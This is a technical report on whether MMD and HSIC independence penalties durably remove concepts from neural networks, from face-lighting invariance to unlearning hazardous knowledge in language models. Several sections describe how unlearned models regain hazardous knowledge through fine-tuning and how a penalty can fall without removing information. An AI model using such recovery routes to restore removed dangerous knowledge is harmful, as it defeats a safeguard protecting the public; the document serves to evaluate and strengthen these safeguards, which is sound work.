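# Do kernel independence penalties durably remove a concept from a model? MMD, HSIC and the unlearning of hazardous knowledge

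## What it means to remove a concept from a model

Concept removal means changing a neural network so that it no longer carries a chosen piece of information, such as the gender of the person a text describes or a body of dangerous technical knowledge. Kernel independence penalties are one way to attempt this. Each is an extra term in the quantity that a network minimises during training, and it measures how strongly the network's internal numbers depend on the unwanted concept. This report covers two of them, the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) and the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). Both use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are. The conclusion that a value near zero means the concept is gone and further training will not bring it back combines several claims, some much safer than others.

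### A face recogniser and a language model

The Extended Yale B collection contains photographs of 38 people under many lighting conditions. A face recogniser should identify a person under any lighting, but shadows change a photograph a great deal. In *Learning unbiased features* (2014), a plain network identified the person correctly in all of its training photographs but in only 72% of new ones. Adding an MMD penalty, which pushed the network's internal description of a face to look the same across five lighting directions, raised the best accuracy on new photographs to about 82%. Lighting is a nuisance factor here, meaning a labelled property of the input that the internal description should not reveal. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) applies an HSIC penalty to the same problem. HSIC can treat the direction of the light as a continuous quantity, so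 the photographs don't need to be sorted into groups.

A newer worry is that language models learn hazardous knowledge from their enormous training sets, which include virology that could help somebody build a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as a stand-in for such knowledge. The questions cover its precursors, neighbours and components, since a public list of the truly dangerous facts would itself help attackers. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specified knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The aim here is to lower the model's score to 25%, the level expected from guessing, while leaving its other abilities alone. Researchers work with a forget set, whose content should be removed, and a retain set, on which behaviour should stay the same.

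Kernel penalties have only recently been applied to this second kind of problem. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) introduced PINT in *Forget What Comes Next*. To their knowledge, it is the first method to use HSIC as the training objective for unlearning in a language model.

### Weights, representations, probes

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by a grid of numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. The weights hold what the network has learned and stay the same from one input to the next, whereas a representation exists only while the network processes a particular input, such as a photograph or sentence.

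In the face recogniser, the last step turns a representation into a guess at a name. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it turns the preceding text into a representation and uses that to compute the probability of every possible next token. For the model to continue "the World Health Organization was founded in" with "1948", the representation must carry information about 1948. PINT tries to reduce such information with a penalty equal to the HSIC between the representations and the tokens that follow them in the forget set.

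Training sets the weights. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the network's answers are bad, and an optimiser nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers it, batch after batch. A training penalty is a second number in the same sum:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The setting λ controls how much accuracy the optimiser can give up to lower the penalty. For the face recogniser, the task loss is high when the network misnames people, and the penalty is high when photographs lit from one side have, as a group, different representations from photographs lit from another. The penalty depends on representations, but the optimiser can change only the weights. It can make any weight change that lowers the combined loss, whether or not a person would describe that change as forgetting.

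Fine-tuning continues training from a model's finished weights, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples. Developers use it to specialize a general model. It is also the obvious attack on an unlearned model. Anyone who has the weights can attempt it, as can customers of any provider that sells fine-tuning.

Researchers test whether a representation carries a concept by training a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the concept's label from a frozen network's representations of many labelled inputs. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) did this for lighting direction in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*. Their classifiers identified the direction about 96% of the time from the raw photographs, and about half the time from the representations of a network trained with an MMD penalty. Guessing among five equally common directions would be correct 20% of the time.

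Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the numbers in a representation, are popular because they are easy to train and unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. But they miss anything encoded in a form that weighted sums can't recover. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a probe of unlimited flexibility may succeed through its own power and reveal little about how the network organises its information. This matters less when testing for removal, because any classifier that beats guesswork on inputs it has not seen shows that the information was present. If a probe fails, however, a different probe might still find the information.

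### Three things "removed" can mean

A developer who says a concept has been removed from a model may mean that the model no longer shows it in its outputs. For example, a language model may fail biology questions. The developer may instead mean that no probe can read the concept from the model's representations, or that a modest amount of fine-tuning won't restore it. These claims are easy to confuse, but experiments show that one can be true when another is false.

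An image classifier can stop recognizing a class while its internal representations still encode it. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, tested seven methods for making a network that sorts photographs into ten classes forget one of them. After one method, SCRUB, the network got 0% of the forgotten class right and 99% of the rest. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) explains how such scores can overstate forgetting. The unlearning methods it examined mostly changed the weights of the final classifying layer, so that they no longer lined up with the forgotten classes, and left the representations in the layers below largely unchanged. Linear probes on these representations recovered the lost performance.

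Some of what a probe finds after unlearning would be present even in a network never trained on the forgotten class. A network trained to tell dogs from horses learns about fur and ears without ever seeing a cat. Yong and colleagues therefore trained ten networks from scratch without the forgotten class and used those as the standard. The SCRUB network answered like a network that had never learned the class, but its internal representations were different. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, the retrained networks' representations of forgotten-class photographs averaged 0.80 with one another, while the SCRUB network's averaged 0.52 with theirs.

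Language models can also retain information after unlearning. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), small decoders trained on the hidden representations of unlearned models recovered material that the models no longer produced. A model could fail every multiple-choice question while its representations remained fully decodable.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, worked out why outputs change before representations do. They trained a small language model on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The model soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but its representations of them stayed intact for orders of magnitude more training steps. A linear probe fitted only on kept rules decoded the deleted ones with accuracy close to 1. The fine-tuning loss steadily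 penalizes producing a deleted rule but not interpreting one, so the representations decayed only as random noise accumulated in the weights.

Varying the learning rate, the size of each training step, supported this. The time until the outputs changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected from a steady push, while the time until the representations decayed was inversely proportional to its square, as expected from noise. An independence penalty applies a steady push to the representations, which ordinary fine-tuning does not, and this is the best reason to expect it to work better.

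Hazardous knowledge is itself an example of a concept that probes miss and fine-tuning restores. Li and colleagues applied the unlearning method CUT, a forerunner of their better-known RMU, to the language model Zephyr-7B. The model's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad general-knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They then trained linear probes at every layer on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that CUT does more than mask the knowledge. But when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its cybersecurity score recovered.

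That last experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. It used a different model, Mistral-7B, and tested cybersecurity instead of biology. Li and colleagues also describe the fine-tuning text as the retain corpus in one place and the forget set in another. If it was the forget set, fine-tuning may have taught the model the knowledge again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. For every method they tried, including RMU, accuracy recovered to at least 88% of its level before unlearning. They note that probes on RMU models also fail to reach high accuracy.

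The design of CUT suggests how a model can pass the probe test but fail the fine-tuning test. CUT changes the weights of only three neighbouring layers, so that hazardous text produces a displaced representation there. Probes at or after those layers receive only the displaced representation. All other layers keep their original weights, so a little fine-tuning may restore the knowledge just by undoing the displacement.

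### The argument in four premises

The case for treating a kernel penalty as lasting removal needs four premises:

1. A low measured penalty means that the representation and the concept are truly independent.
2. Independence at a layer defeats every probe there.
3. What no probe can read is no longer stored in the model.
4. What is no longer stored cannot return cheaply.

If all four held, a developer could determine durability from the training log alone. Shkabrii and colleagues claim much less for PINT. They write that passing current benchmarks "does not prove that the information can never be recovered", and they recommend careful data selection and access control alongside unlearning.

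The weak part of premise 1 is the word "measured". Independence is a property of whole distributions, but training computes the penalty on small batches with one particular kernel. If that kernel is barely sensitive to a dependence, the penalty will be small even though the dependence remains.

Premise 2 is a mathematical fact. If the representation has the same distribution whatever the value of the concept, then so does anything computed from it alone, including a probe's answer. The probe can then do no better than guess according to how common each value is. This guarantee can fail when a method enforces something weaker than independence. LEACE, for example, is an erasure method that gives every group the same average representation, which is enough to defeat linear probes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used it at layer 9 of the image network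 DINOv2 to hide the background of a photograph, and left all the network's weights free to train. A newly fitted linear probe fell to 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a nonlinear probe on the same representation stayed above 0.98. The averages matched, but the variation around them still differed between backgrounds, and within two layers the network had turned that difference back into a form a linear probe could use. With a suitable kernel, MMD and HSIC detect differences of this kind as well as differences in averages, so penalizing them comes closer to enforcing independence than LEACE does.

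Premise 3 moves from a claim about representations to a claim about weights, and it is the premise that the unlearning results already call into question. A probe only tests what the network computes for the inputs the experimenter chose. Deeb and Roger state that linear probes are not powerful enough to detect information in the weights. If knowledge were still stored but not used, a probe test would give the same result as if the knowledge were gone.

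How far premise 4 holds depends on the kind of knowledge. Deeb and Roger give the example of the World Health Organization, which was founded in 1948 but could just as plausibly have been founded in 1949. If the model's weights would be the same whichever year was correct, fine-tuning on other facts cannot restore the date, and someone has to supply it. The direction of the light in a photograph doesn't have to be supplied separately, because it is visible in the photograph.

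The grammar experiment offers some support for premise 4, but it also shows that relearning can be slow when a concept is deeply suppressed, as well as when it is absent. Luo and colleagues took models whose outputs had changed but whose representations had not yet decayed, and retrained them on the full grammar. The models relearned most of the deleted rules much faster than a fresh network learned them, and this advantage was mostly gone once the representations had decayed. But relearning had already begun to slow down while probes could still decode the deleted rules almost perfectly, because longer fine-tuning kept making those rules less probable and took more steps to undo.

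## How MMD and HSIC measure dependence, and what a small value leaves open

Whether a low penalty means independence depends on what the penalty sums. MMD and HSIC both average kernel scores over pairs of inputs, so small cases are easy to check by hand.

### From matching averages to MMD

The simplest way to compare two groups of representations is to subtract their averages. Suppose each representation is a single number. Photographs lit from the left have the values −1 and 1, and photographs lit from the right both have the value 0. Both groups average 0, so subtracting the averages shows no difference. But if we square every number first, the averages become 1 and 0, because squaring turns the difference in spread into a difference in averages. MMD also compares averages, but it does so for many transformed versions of the data, called features.

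A kernel saves us from writing that list out. For two points x and y, the kernel k(x, y) multiplies the matching entries of their feature lists and adds up the results, and for many useful kernels a short formula gives the same answer. The Gaussian kernel is the usual choice:

k(x, y) = exp(−(distance between x and y)² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the bandwidth, the distance scale at which the kernel treats two points as similar. Identical points score 1, points one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and points three bandwidths apart score 0.01. The feature list behind this formula is infinitely long, but some other kernels have short lists. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for instance, compares only means and variances, so it can't distinguish groups that agree on both.

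Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD as the distance between the average feature lists of two distributions P and Q. Its square is:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

In this formula, x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E means the average over all such draws. The first two terms measure how similar members of the same group are, and the third measures how similar members of different groups are. If the groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

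A developer has only samples, say m points from one group and n from the other, and replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The subscript b stands for biased. The first two sums include each point paired with itself, and since those pairs always score 1, the estimate is too high on average. The unbiased version, which can be negative, leaves out those pairs and divides by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead.

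For the groups {0, 1} and {1, 2} with a bandwidth of 1, points at distance 1 score 0.607 and points at distance 2 score 0.135. Within each group, the four ordered pairs score 1, 1, 0.607 and 0.607, which average 0.803. Between the groups, the scores are 0.607, 0.135, 1 and 0.607, which average 0.587. The biased estimate is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587, or about 0.43. The unbiased estimate, which leaves out self-pairs, is only 0.04, so self-pairs account for most of the biased estimate. Two points per group are too few for either estimate to be good evidence of whether the underlying distributions differ.

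MMD is also, in effect, the score of the best smooth probe. To construct that probe, we place a Gaussian bump on every point, average the bumps within each group, and subtract one average curve from the other. Gretton and colleagues call the result the witness function. In the example it equals 0.43 at 0, zero at 1 and −0.43 at 2. Its average is 0.22 over the first group and −0.22 over the second, and the gap between them is 0.43, which is again the squared MMD. Among all functions of a given size, the witness function separates the two groups' averages the most. Size here means a norm that grows quickly when a function varies over distances shorter than the bandwidth, so a probe that varies more sharply may do much better.

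### HSIC compares similarities

MMD compares groups in pairs, which takes a lot of computation when a concept has many values. Fifty lighting conditions, for example, make 1,225 pairs. In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) describe this quadratic growth as a limitation of such penalties.

HSIC doesn't require groups. It measures whether inputs with similar representations also tend to have similar concept values. Formally, it is the squared MMD between two distributions of pairs. In the joint distribution, each representation z is paired with the concept value s of the same input. In the product of the marginals, each representation is paired with the concept value of a randomly drawn input. If the representation carries no information about the concept, the two distributions are the same.

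The usual estimate from m inputs is:

HSIC = tr(KHLH) / m²

- K is an m-by-m table of representation similarities. The entry in row i and column j is k(zᵢ, zⱼ).
- L is the same kind of table for the concept, with entries l(sᵢ, sⱼ). The kernel l can be Gaussian for a continuous concept. For a discrete one it is usually a delta kernel, which is 1 if two inputs have the same label and 0 otherwise.
- H is the centring matrix, I − (1/m)J, where I is the identity matrix and J is all ones. Multiplying L by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages, so that every row and column of HLH adds up to zero.
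- tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Here it amounts to multiplying each entry of K by the matching entry of HLH and adding everything up.

Without centring, the sum would be large whenever all the representations were similar, whether or not they depended on the concept. After centring, same-label pairs usually count positively and different-label pairs negatively. The estimate has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

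When the concept is binary, HSIC turns out to be MMD with a different constant in front. Suppose a fraction p of the inputs have label 1 and the rest have label 0, and that l is the delta kernel. The rows of L for label-1 inputs average p, the rows for label-0 inputs average 1 − p, and the whole table averages p² + (1 − p)². Subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average leaves only three different values in HLH:

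- 2(1 − p)² for two inputs with label 1
- 2p² for two inputs with label 0
- −2p(1 − p) for two inputs with different labels

Now let A be the average of K over label-1 pairs, B its average over label-0 pairs, and C its average over mixed pairs. Label-1 pairs make up p² of the table, label-0 pairs (1 − p)², and mixed pairs 2p(1 − p). Multiplying each share by its average and its centred value gives:

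HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)²A + 2p²(1 − p)²B − 4p²(1 − p)²C = 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD²

The last step holds because A + B − 2C is the biased estimate of MMD². For the four points above, p is one half, the factor is 1/8, and HSIC is 0.054.

*Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* proves a more general version, in which HSIC with a delta kernel is a weighted sum of the MMDs between every pair of groups. Its appendix gives the constant in the binary case as p²(1 − p)², without the 2, but this makes no practical difference because λ multiplies the whole penalty. In its experiments, training on the full set of faces took three minutes with the HSIC penalty, ten with the MMD penalty, and two with neither.

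The factor 2p²(1 − p)² matters when reading a training log. It is 0.125 when half the inputs have the concept and about 0.0002 when one in a hundred does, so the same separation between the two groups gives an HSIC about 640 times smaller in the second case. If HSIC is tiny for a rare concept, a developer can't tell from that number alone whether the representation barely separates the two groups or the concept is just uncommon.

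### Zero and nearly zero

If the population MMD is exactly zero and the kernel is characteristic, the two distributions are identical and no probe can beat guessing. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, give a simple way to check whether a kernel is characteristic. Any distribution can be described as a combination of waves of different frequencies, from broad swells to fine ripples. For kernels that depend only on the difference between two points, the squared MMD is a weighted total over frequencies:

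MMD² = sum over frequencies of (kernel's weight at that frequency) × (difference between P and Q at that frequency)²

On a circle, a kernel of this type is characteristic exactly when its weight is positive at every frequency other than zero. Frequency zero doesn't matter because every distribution has a total probability of 1. The Gaussian kernel meets this condition. A cosine kernel puts all its weight on a single frequency, so two distributions that differ only at another frequency have an MMD of zero.

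But the Gaussian kernel's weights shrink very quickly as the frequency rises. They never reach zero, so the theorem still holds, but at high frequencies they are so small that even a large difference between the groups contributes almost nothing.

For example, suppose two groups are distributed on a circle of length 1, one with density 1 + cos(2πkx) and the other with density 1 − cos(2πkx), for some positive whole number k. Each group is concentrated in k stripes, and one group's stripes lie in the other's gaps. Increasing k makes the stripes thinner but doesn't change how much the groups overlap. If the groups are equally common, the best possible probe guesses the first group where the cosine is positive and the second where it is negative, and it is right with probability 1/2 + 1/π, or about 82%, for every k.

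The MMD behaves very differently. The densities differ by 2cos(2πkx), which is a difference of 1 at frequency k and 1 at frequency −k. A Gaussian kernel wrapped round the circle has weight σ√(2π) exp(−2π²σ²n²) at frequency n. Therefore:

MMD² = 2σ√(2π) exp(−2π²σ²k²)

The table uses a bandwidth of 0.1. Its last column divides MMD² by the sampling noise for 1,000 points per group, which is the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate when both groups are spread evenly round the circle. Gretton and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.00096.

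| k | Best probe's accuracy | MMD² | MMD² as a multiple of sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 | 430 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.085 | 89 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.0036 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 82% | 0.00041 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.0000000013 | 0.0000014 |

By k = 6 the measured dependence is indistinguishable from noise. At k = 10 it is about 700,000 times smaller than the noise, and reducing the noise to that size would take roughly 700 million points per group. HSIC is one eighth of these values, so it shrinks too, even though the representation contains as much information about the group as before.

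The 1,000 points per group are enough to find the pattern, but a kernel of bandwidth 0.1 blurs the stripes together, since each stripe and gap together take up only 0.1 of the circle. Even a crude probe can find the pattern by dividing the circle into forty equal arcs, with about fifty training points in each, and guessing whichever group is more common in an arc. At k = 10, every arc lies entirely within a stripe or a gap, and about 82% of its points come from one group. The more common group in an arc's training points is therefore almost always the more common group there overall, and the probe reaches nearly the best possible accuracy.

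For any function f, the difference between its averages over the two groups is at most its norm times the MMD. A small MMD therefore rules out good probes of modest norm but constrains probes of large norm very little. For example, the averages of cos(2πkx) differ by exactly 1 at every k, but its norm grows from only 1.6 at k = 1 to about 27,000 at k = 10. Total variation, a distance that counts any difference in probability equally at every scale, limits every probe. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that MMD is the weaker distance, because it must go to zero when total variation does, but the converse fails.

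They also added a sine ripple to a uniform distribution and to a bell curve, then estimated the MMD² between each original and its rippled version from 1,000 samples, averaged over 100 repetitions. For the Gaussian kernel and a tent-shaped one, the estimate shrank towards zero as the ripple became finer. They then proved, under mild conditions on the kernel, that for any positive threshold, some pair of different distributions has an MMD below it. So there is no universal MMD cut-off below which a developer can declare the concept gone.

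The stripes are a constructed example, and there is no reason to think a network trained with an MMD penalty will arrange its representations in ten bands. That might be harder to learn than mixing the groups. The example shows only that we can't tell from the penalty value in the training log whether the network has mixed the groups or separated them into bands.

### How a penalty can fall without removing anything

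A much easier way to lower the penalty is to shrink the representation. Dividing every number in the earlier example by 100 changes the groups to {0, 0.01} and {0.01, 0.02}. With the bandwidth still at 1, the squared MMD falls from 0.43 to 0.0001. No information is lost, because a probe or the next layer of the network can multiply everything by 100 again. Any penalty with a fixed bandwidth can be lowered this way unless something else in training controls the scale of the representation.

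The usual remedy is the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between points in the sample. If the developer recomputes the bandwidth during training, shrinking the representation shrinks the bandwidth too, so the penalty doesn't change. Gretton and colleagues recommend the median as a compromise between bandwidths that are too small and too large, and call it a heuristic.

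At one extreme, the bandwidth σ is much too large, so every pair scores close to 1 and MMD² is approximately the squared difference between the group averages divided by σ². With a bandwidth of 10, for example, the groups {0, 1} and {1, 2} have an MMD² of 0.01, almost exactly what the approximation gives. The penalty then only weakly pushes the group averages together and is almost insensitive to other differences, so a nonlinear probe may still recover the concept, as it may after LEACE.

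At the other extreme, the bandwidth is much too small. Every point is similar only to itself, so the unbiased estimate is zero and the biased one is a constant that depends only on the sample sizes. The optimiser follows the gradient, which is the rate at which the penalty changes as the weights change. For two points ten bandwidths apart, the kernel score is about 2 × 10⁻²², and moving either point a little barely changes it. The penalty's gradient is therefore almost zero, however different the groups are, and gives the optimiser no useful signal.

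It is easy to choose too small a bandwidth by accident in a large network. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, are typically about 90 apart, so a bandwidth of 1 is far too small for them, though it looks like a sensible default. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore varied the bandwidth when they tested PINT.

### Small batches and new data

Training adds uncertainty because it computes the penalty on a few dozen inputs at a time. In the circle example, a batch of 64 points split evenly between the groups gives an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.03. This is larger than the true value at k = 4, which is 0.02, so a single low reading from such a batch is weak evidence that the true value is low.

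This is less damaging to training than to measurement. The errors in an unbiased estimate average out over thousands of batches, so the optimiser can still respond to a dependence too weak to detect in any one batch. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* acknowledges that the method could fail if batches were too small to estimate HSIC, but reports no such failure over a reasonable range of settings. The biased estimate needs more care because its expected value is above zero even for identical groups. In a batch of this size it is 0.047 on the circle, and the excess is generally larger when the points are more spread out. An optimiser can therefore reduce the excess by pulling all the representations together, regardless of group.

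Dependence on a rare concept is harder to measure with small batches. If one input in a hundred has the concept, about 53% of random batches of 64 contain no example of it. In those batches every entry of L is the same, so centring turns them all into zeros and HSIC is exactly zero. Most of the remaining batches contain a single example. A developer can balance the batches by drawing equally from both groups, but only with labels that reliably identify the rare inputs in advance.

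No test, whatever its kernel, can detect every difference between distributions from a fixed number of samples. Gretton and colleagues show this by starting with a distribution P and a sample size m, say 1,000. They draw m² points from P, here a million, and let Q be the distribution that picks one of those points at random. If P is continuous, Q is completely different from it, since someone with the list of points could recognise every draw from Q. Yet 1,000 draws from Q will more often than not contain no repeats, and they then look exactly like 1,000 draws from P. A guarantee that a test will find a difference therefore needs an assumption about what the difference looks like.

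A representation can be independent of a concept on one set of data and dependent on it elsewhere, because the penalty compares the groups only as they appear in training. A face recogniser that produces matching representations for 38 people under five kinds of light might not do so for a thirty-ninth person or a sixth kind of light. Chevalley and colleagues write that, without further assumptions, there is no theoretical reason to expect a representation with the same distribution across the training domains to do better on new ones. Testing on fresh data from the same source would show whether the network had merely fitted its training examples, but not what happens when the population, camera or subject matter changes.

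A weak test can make a penalty look more effective than it is. In one experiment, Chevalley and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data with a Gaussian MMD penalty and batches of 64. At the strongest setting, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the unwanted variable fell to 50%, which they describe as perfect invariance. However, the classifier was linear and the test set had only 200 examples, so the result is good evidence only that the group averages match. The penalty also removed most of the information the network was supposed to keep, leaving accuracy on the target variable at 54.2%, barely above guessing.

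### Several bandwidths, learned kernels and permutation tests

A developer can use several bandwidths instead of relying on one. Adding kernels adds their squared MMDs, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the sum of a characteristic kernel and another kernel of the same general type is still characteristic. In the circle example at k = 10, adding a kernel with a bandwidth of 0.01 raises the squared MMD from about a billionth to 0.04, which is roughly 110 times the narrow kernel's sampling noise for 1,000 points per group. *MMD-B-Fair* (Deka and Sutherland, 2023) uses a grid of bandwidths to stop a network from retaining information at a scale that one kernel misses.

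*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) notes that the standard kernel test often performs poorly on high-dimensional data and depends heavily on the choice of kernel, and it proposes the same remedy of combining several kernels. The grid doesn't eliminate the problem, since at k = 100 the narrower kernel fails just as the wider one did at k = 10. But it forces any remaining dependence into a finer pattern, which is presumably harder for the network to produce and for a later layer to use.

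Deep kernels, which Deka and Sutherland describe, go further by passing each point through a second neural network and applying a Gaussian kernel to the result. The second network can learn to stretch out a striped pattern until even a broad kernel separates the groups. It is trained to maximise the MMD² relative to the standard deviation of its estimate, which roughly determines the chance of detecting a difference in a large sample. Maximising the MMD alone isn't enough, because a large MMD with a lot of noise is no easier to detect than a small one with very little. Deka and Sutherland point out that training a classifier to tell the groups apart is a special case of this approach.

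When a learned kernel is used as a penalty, it has to keep changing as the representation does. One network searches for a kernel that separates the groups, while another changes the representation to make them harder to separate. This catches many differences that a fixed kernel would miss, but it gives up the simplicity that made kernel penalties attractive. The final penalty can also be low because the kernel search got stuck, even if the representation still depends on the group.

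The third reply is to leave the penalty as it is and test the finished representation on held-out data. This is how a permutation test works for HSIC:

1. Freeze the network and compute representations for inputs that played no part in training.
2. Compute HSIC between these representations and the true concept labels.
3. Shuffle the labels among the inputs at random, which destroys any dependence, and compute HSIC again. Repeat this several hundred times.
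4. Report dependence if the true value is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

The shuffled values show how large HSIC would be by chance with this sample, kernel and mix of labels. A value of 0.0001 may be far above them in one setting and well below them in another, so comparing HSIC with them solves the problem of the rare concept. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*, note that permutation thresholds for MMD are valid at any sample size but slow to compute, because every shuffle takes time proportional to the square of the sample size. Their alternative splits the sample and rescales the statistic so that its threshold comes from the standard normal distribution, with a slight loss of power. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) also avoids shuffling, with a similarly small loss of power when samples are large.

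Deka and Sutherland tried putting such a threshold inside the training objective, but optimisation rarely brought the estimated chance of detecting the sensitive attribute below about one half. They traced this to computing the threshold and the MMD from the same samples. Using separate samples helped but halved the effective batch size, and they eventually optimised an approximation that needs no shuffling.

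A held-out test can show that dependence remains despite a low penalty. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) trained image classifiers on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their HSIC-based penalty pushed the representation towards whichever of three independence conditions it could satisfy most easily. One condition was independence from the picture's style. The other two were conditional, for instance independence from style among pictures of the same kind of object. After training, they ran a permutation test on the condition with the smallest violation. The experiment had four versions, each leaving out a different style, and the test rejected the condition in all four, with p-values between 0.008 and 0.037. Behnam and Wang conclude that none of the three conditions held exactly.

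Rejecting independence doesn't show how much information is left. With enough data, a permutation test will detect a dependence too slight to help any probe, and a p-value of 0.01 is compatible with a probe accuracy of 51% or 99%. To measure the leakage, a developer needs to train probes.

A test that finds no dependence is harder to interpret, because the 95% threshold limits false alarms but not missed dependence. An independent representation fails the test only about one time in twenty. For the stripes at k = 10, a permutation test with a bandwidth of 0.1 and 1,000 points per group would report a difference about 5% of the time, the same rate as if the groups were identical, yet the forty-arc probe still classified 82% of new points correctly.

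## MMD penalties against nuisance factors, and what later classifiers recovered

To use an MMD penalty, a developer chooses a hidden layer and splits each training batch into groups by the nuisance factor. With two groups, the developer adds to the task loss λ times the squared MMD between their representations at that layer. The penalty directly changes only the weights at or below the chosen layer. The layers above learn to do the task from the resulting representation.

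With more than two groups, the early methods compared each group with the pooled data:

penalty = Σ (distance between group s's average features and the pooled average features)², summed over all groups s

With five lighting directions, this method takes five comparisons instead of ten. If the groups are equally large, the result equals the sum of the squared MMDs over all ten pairs, divided by five.

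### The first experiments

In its face experiment, *Learning unbiased features* (2014) applied the penalty to the second of two hidden layers. The training set had 190 photographs, one of each of the 38 people under each of five lighting directions, which left about 2,000 for testing. Since every lighting group contained the same people, the network could in principle match the groups without losing any information about identity.

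Identity accuracy rose to about 82% only with a Gaussian kernel. With a linear kernel, which compares only averages, it reached 78%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because there was no validation set and they are the best results on the test photographs. They are also little evidence of removal, because the experiment had no classifier for lighting. A network can get better at recognising people while its representations still reveal where the light came from.

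A smaller experiment in the same paper did include such a classifier. The experiment used autoencoders, which compress an input into a representation and then reconstruct the input from it. The inputs were handwritten digits, and the MMD penalty compared clean digits with copies in which random pixels had been set to zero. A standard classifier, which would score 50% by guessing, told clean from noisy digits with 78.6% accuracy from an ordinary autoencoder's representations and 61.1% from those of an autoencoder trained with the penalty.

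Louizos and colleagues made probes a central test of their Variational Fair Autoencoder. The MMD penalty is only one part of the model that discourages it from storing the nuisance factor. The decoder, which reconstructs the input, receives the factor directly, so the representation doesn't need to carry it. The encoder also samples each representation at random from a range of possible ones, and Louizos and colleagues found that this noise helped with invariance. They added the MMD penalty mainly for cases where the label to be predicted is correlated with the nuisance factor.

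Three of the data sets Louizos and colleagues used came from research on fairness: Adult (45,222 people, high or low income), German (1,000 people, good or bad credit) and Health (147,473 patients, admitted to hospital within a year or not). The factor to hide in Health was age. Louizos and colleagues write that it was age in Adult and gender in German. Botros and Tomczak (2018), in *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, used the same data splits but give gender for Adult and age for German, which fits a plot in the original paper that colours the Adult data by gender.

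On the Health data set, a linear probe did no better than guessing when the model had the MMD penalty, but a random forest, which can use nonlinear patterns, still beat guessing. On German, no probe beat guessing for any method, with or without MMD, so that data set provides little evidence about the penalty's effect.

The linear probe was more accurate than the random forest on Amazon product reviews, where the model had to hide which of two product categories a review came from. Across twelve pairings of categories, the probe was right 56% to 60% of the time and the random forest 53% to 56%. On the faces, the probe identified the lighting direction 56.5% of the time and the random forest 43.5%. Louizos and colleagues describe the lighting as effectively removed. The fall from 96% is large, but the linear probe was still right nearly three times as often as guessing would be.

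### Treating the light as a continuous direction

*Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* repeated the face experiment and added its own model, which received the exact direction of the light and used an HSIC penalty instead of MMD. It also trained both models without their penalties, which separates the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the design. The table reports its classification errors as accuracies. The last two columns show the error of probes that estimated the direction of the light, so a larger error means less leakage.

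| Model | Person correct | Lighting group correct, random forest | Lighting group correct, linear | Direction error, random forest | Direction error, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given lighting groups, no penalty | 74% | 77% | 99% | 14.0° | 8.6° |
| Given lighting groups, MMD penalty | 69% | 49% | 58% | 23.6° | 19.9° |
| Given light direction, no penalty | 75% | 75% | 90% | 12.3° | 2.6° |
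| Given light direction, HSIC penalty | 75% | 48% | 71% | 36.2° | 28.0° |

Both penalties clearly work, in that every probe does worse on the penalised model, but which works better depends on the probe. HSIC leaves larger errors in degrees, but a linear classifier identifies the lighting group from its representations 71% of the time, compared with 58% for MMD. The paper concludes that its HSIC model is more invariant to lighting direction, which the table's last two columns support. The table doesn't give the error of a guess that ignores the representation, so it's hard to say how close 28° comes to complete removal.

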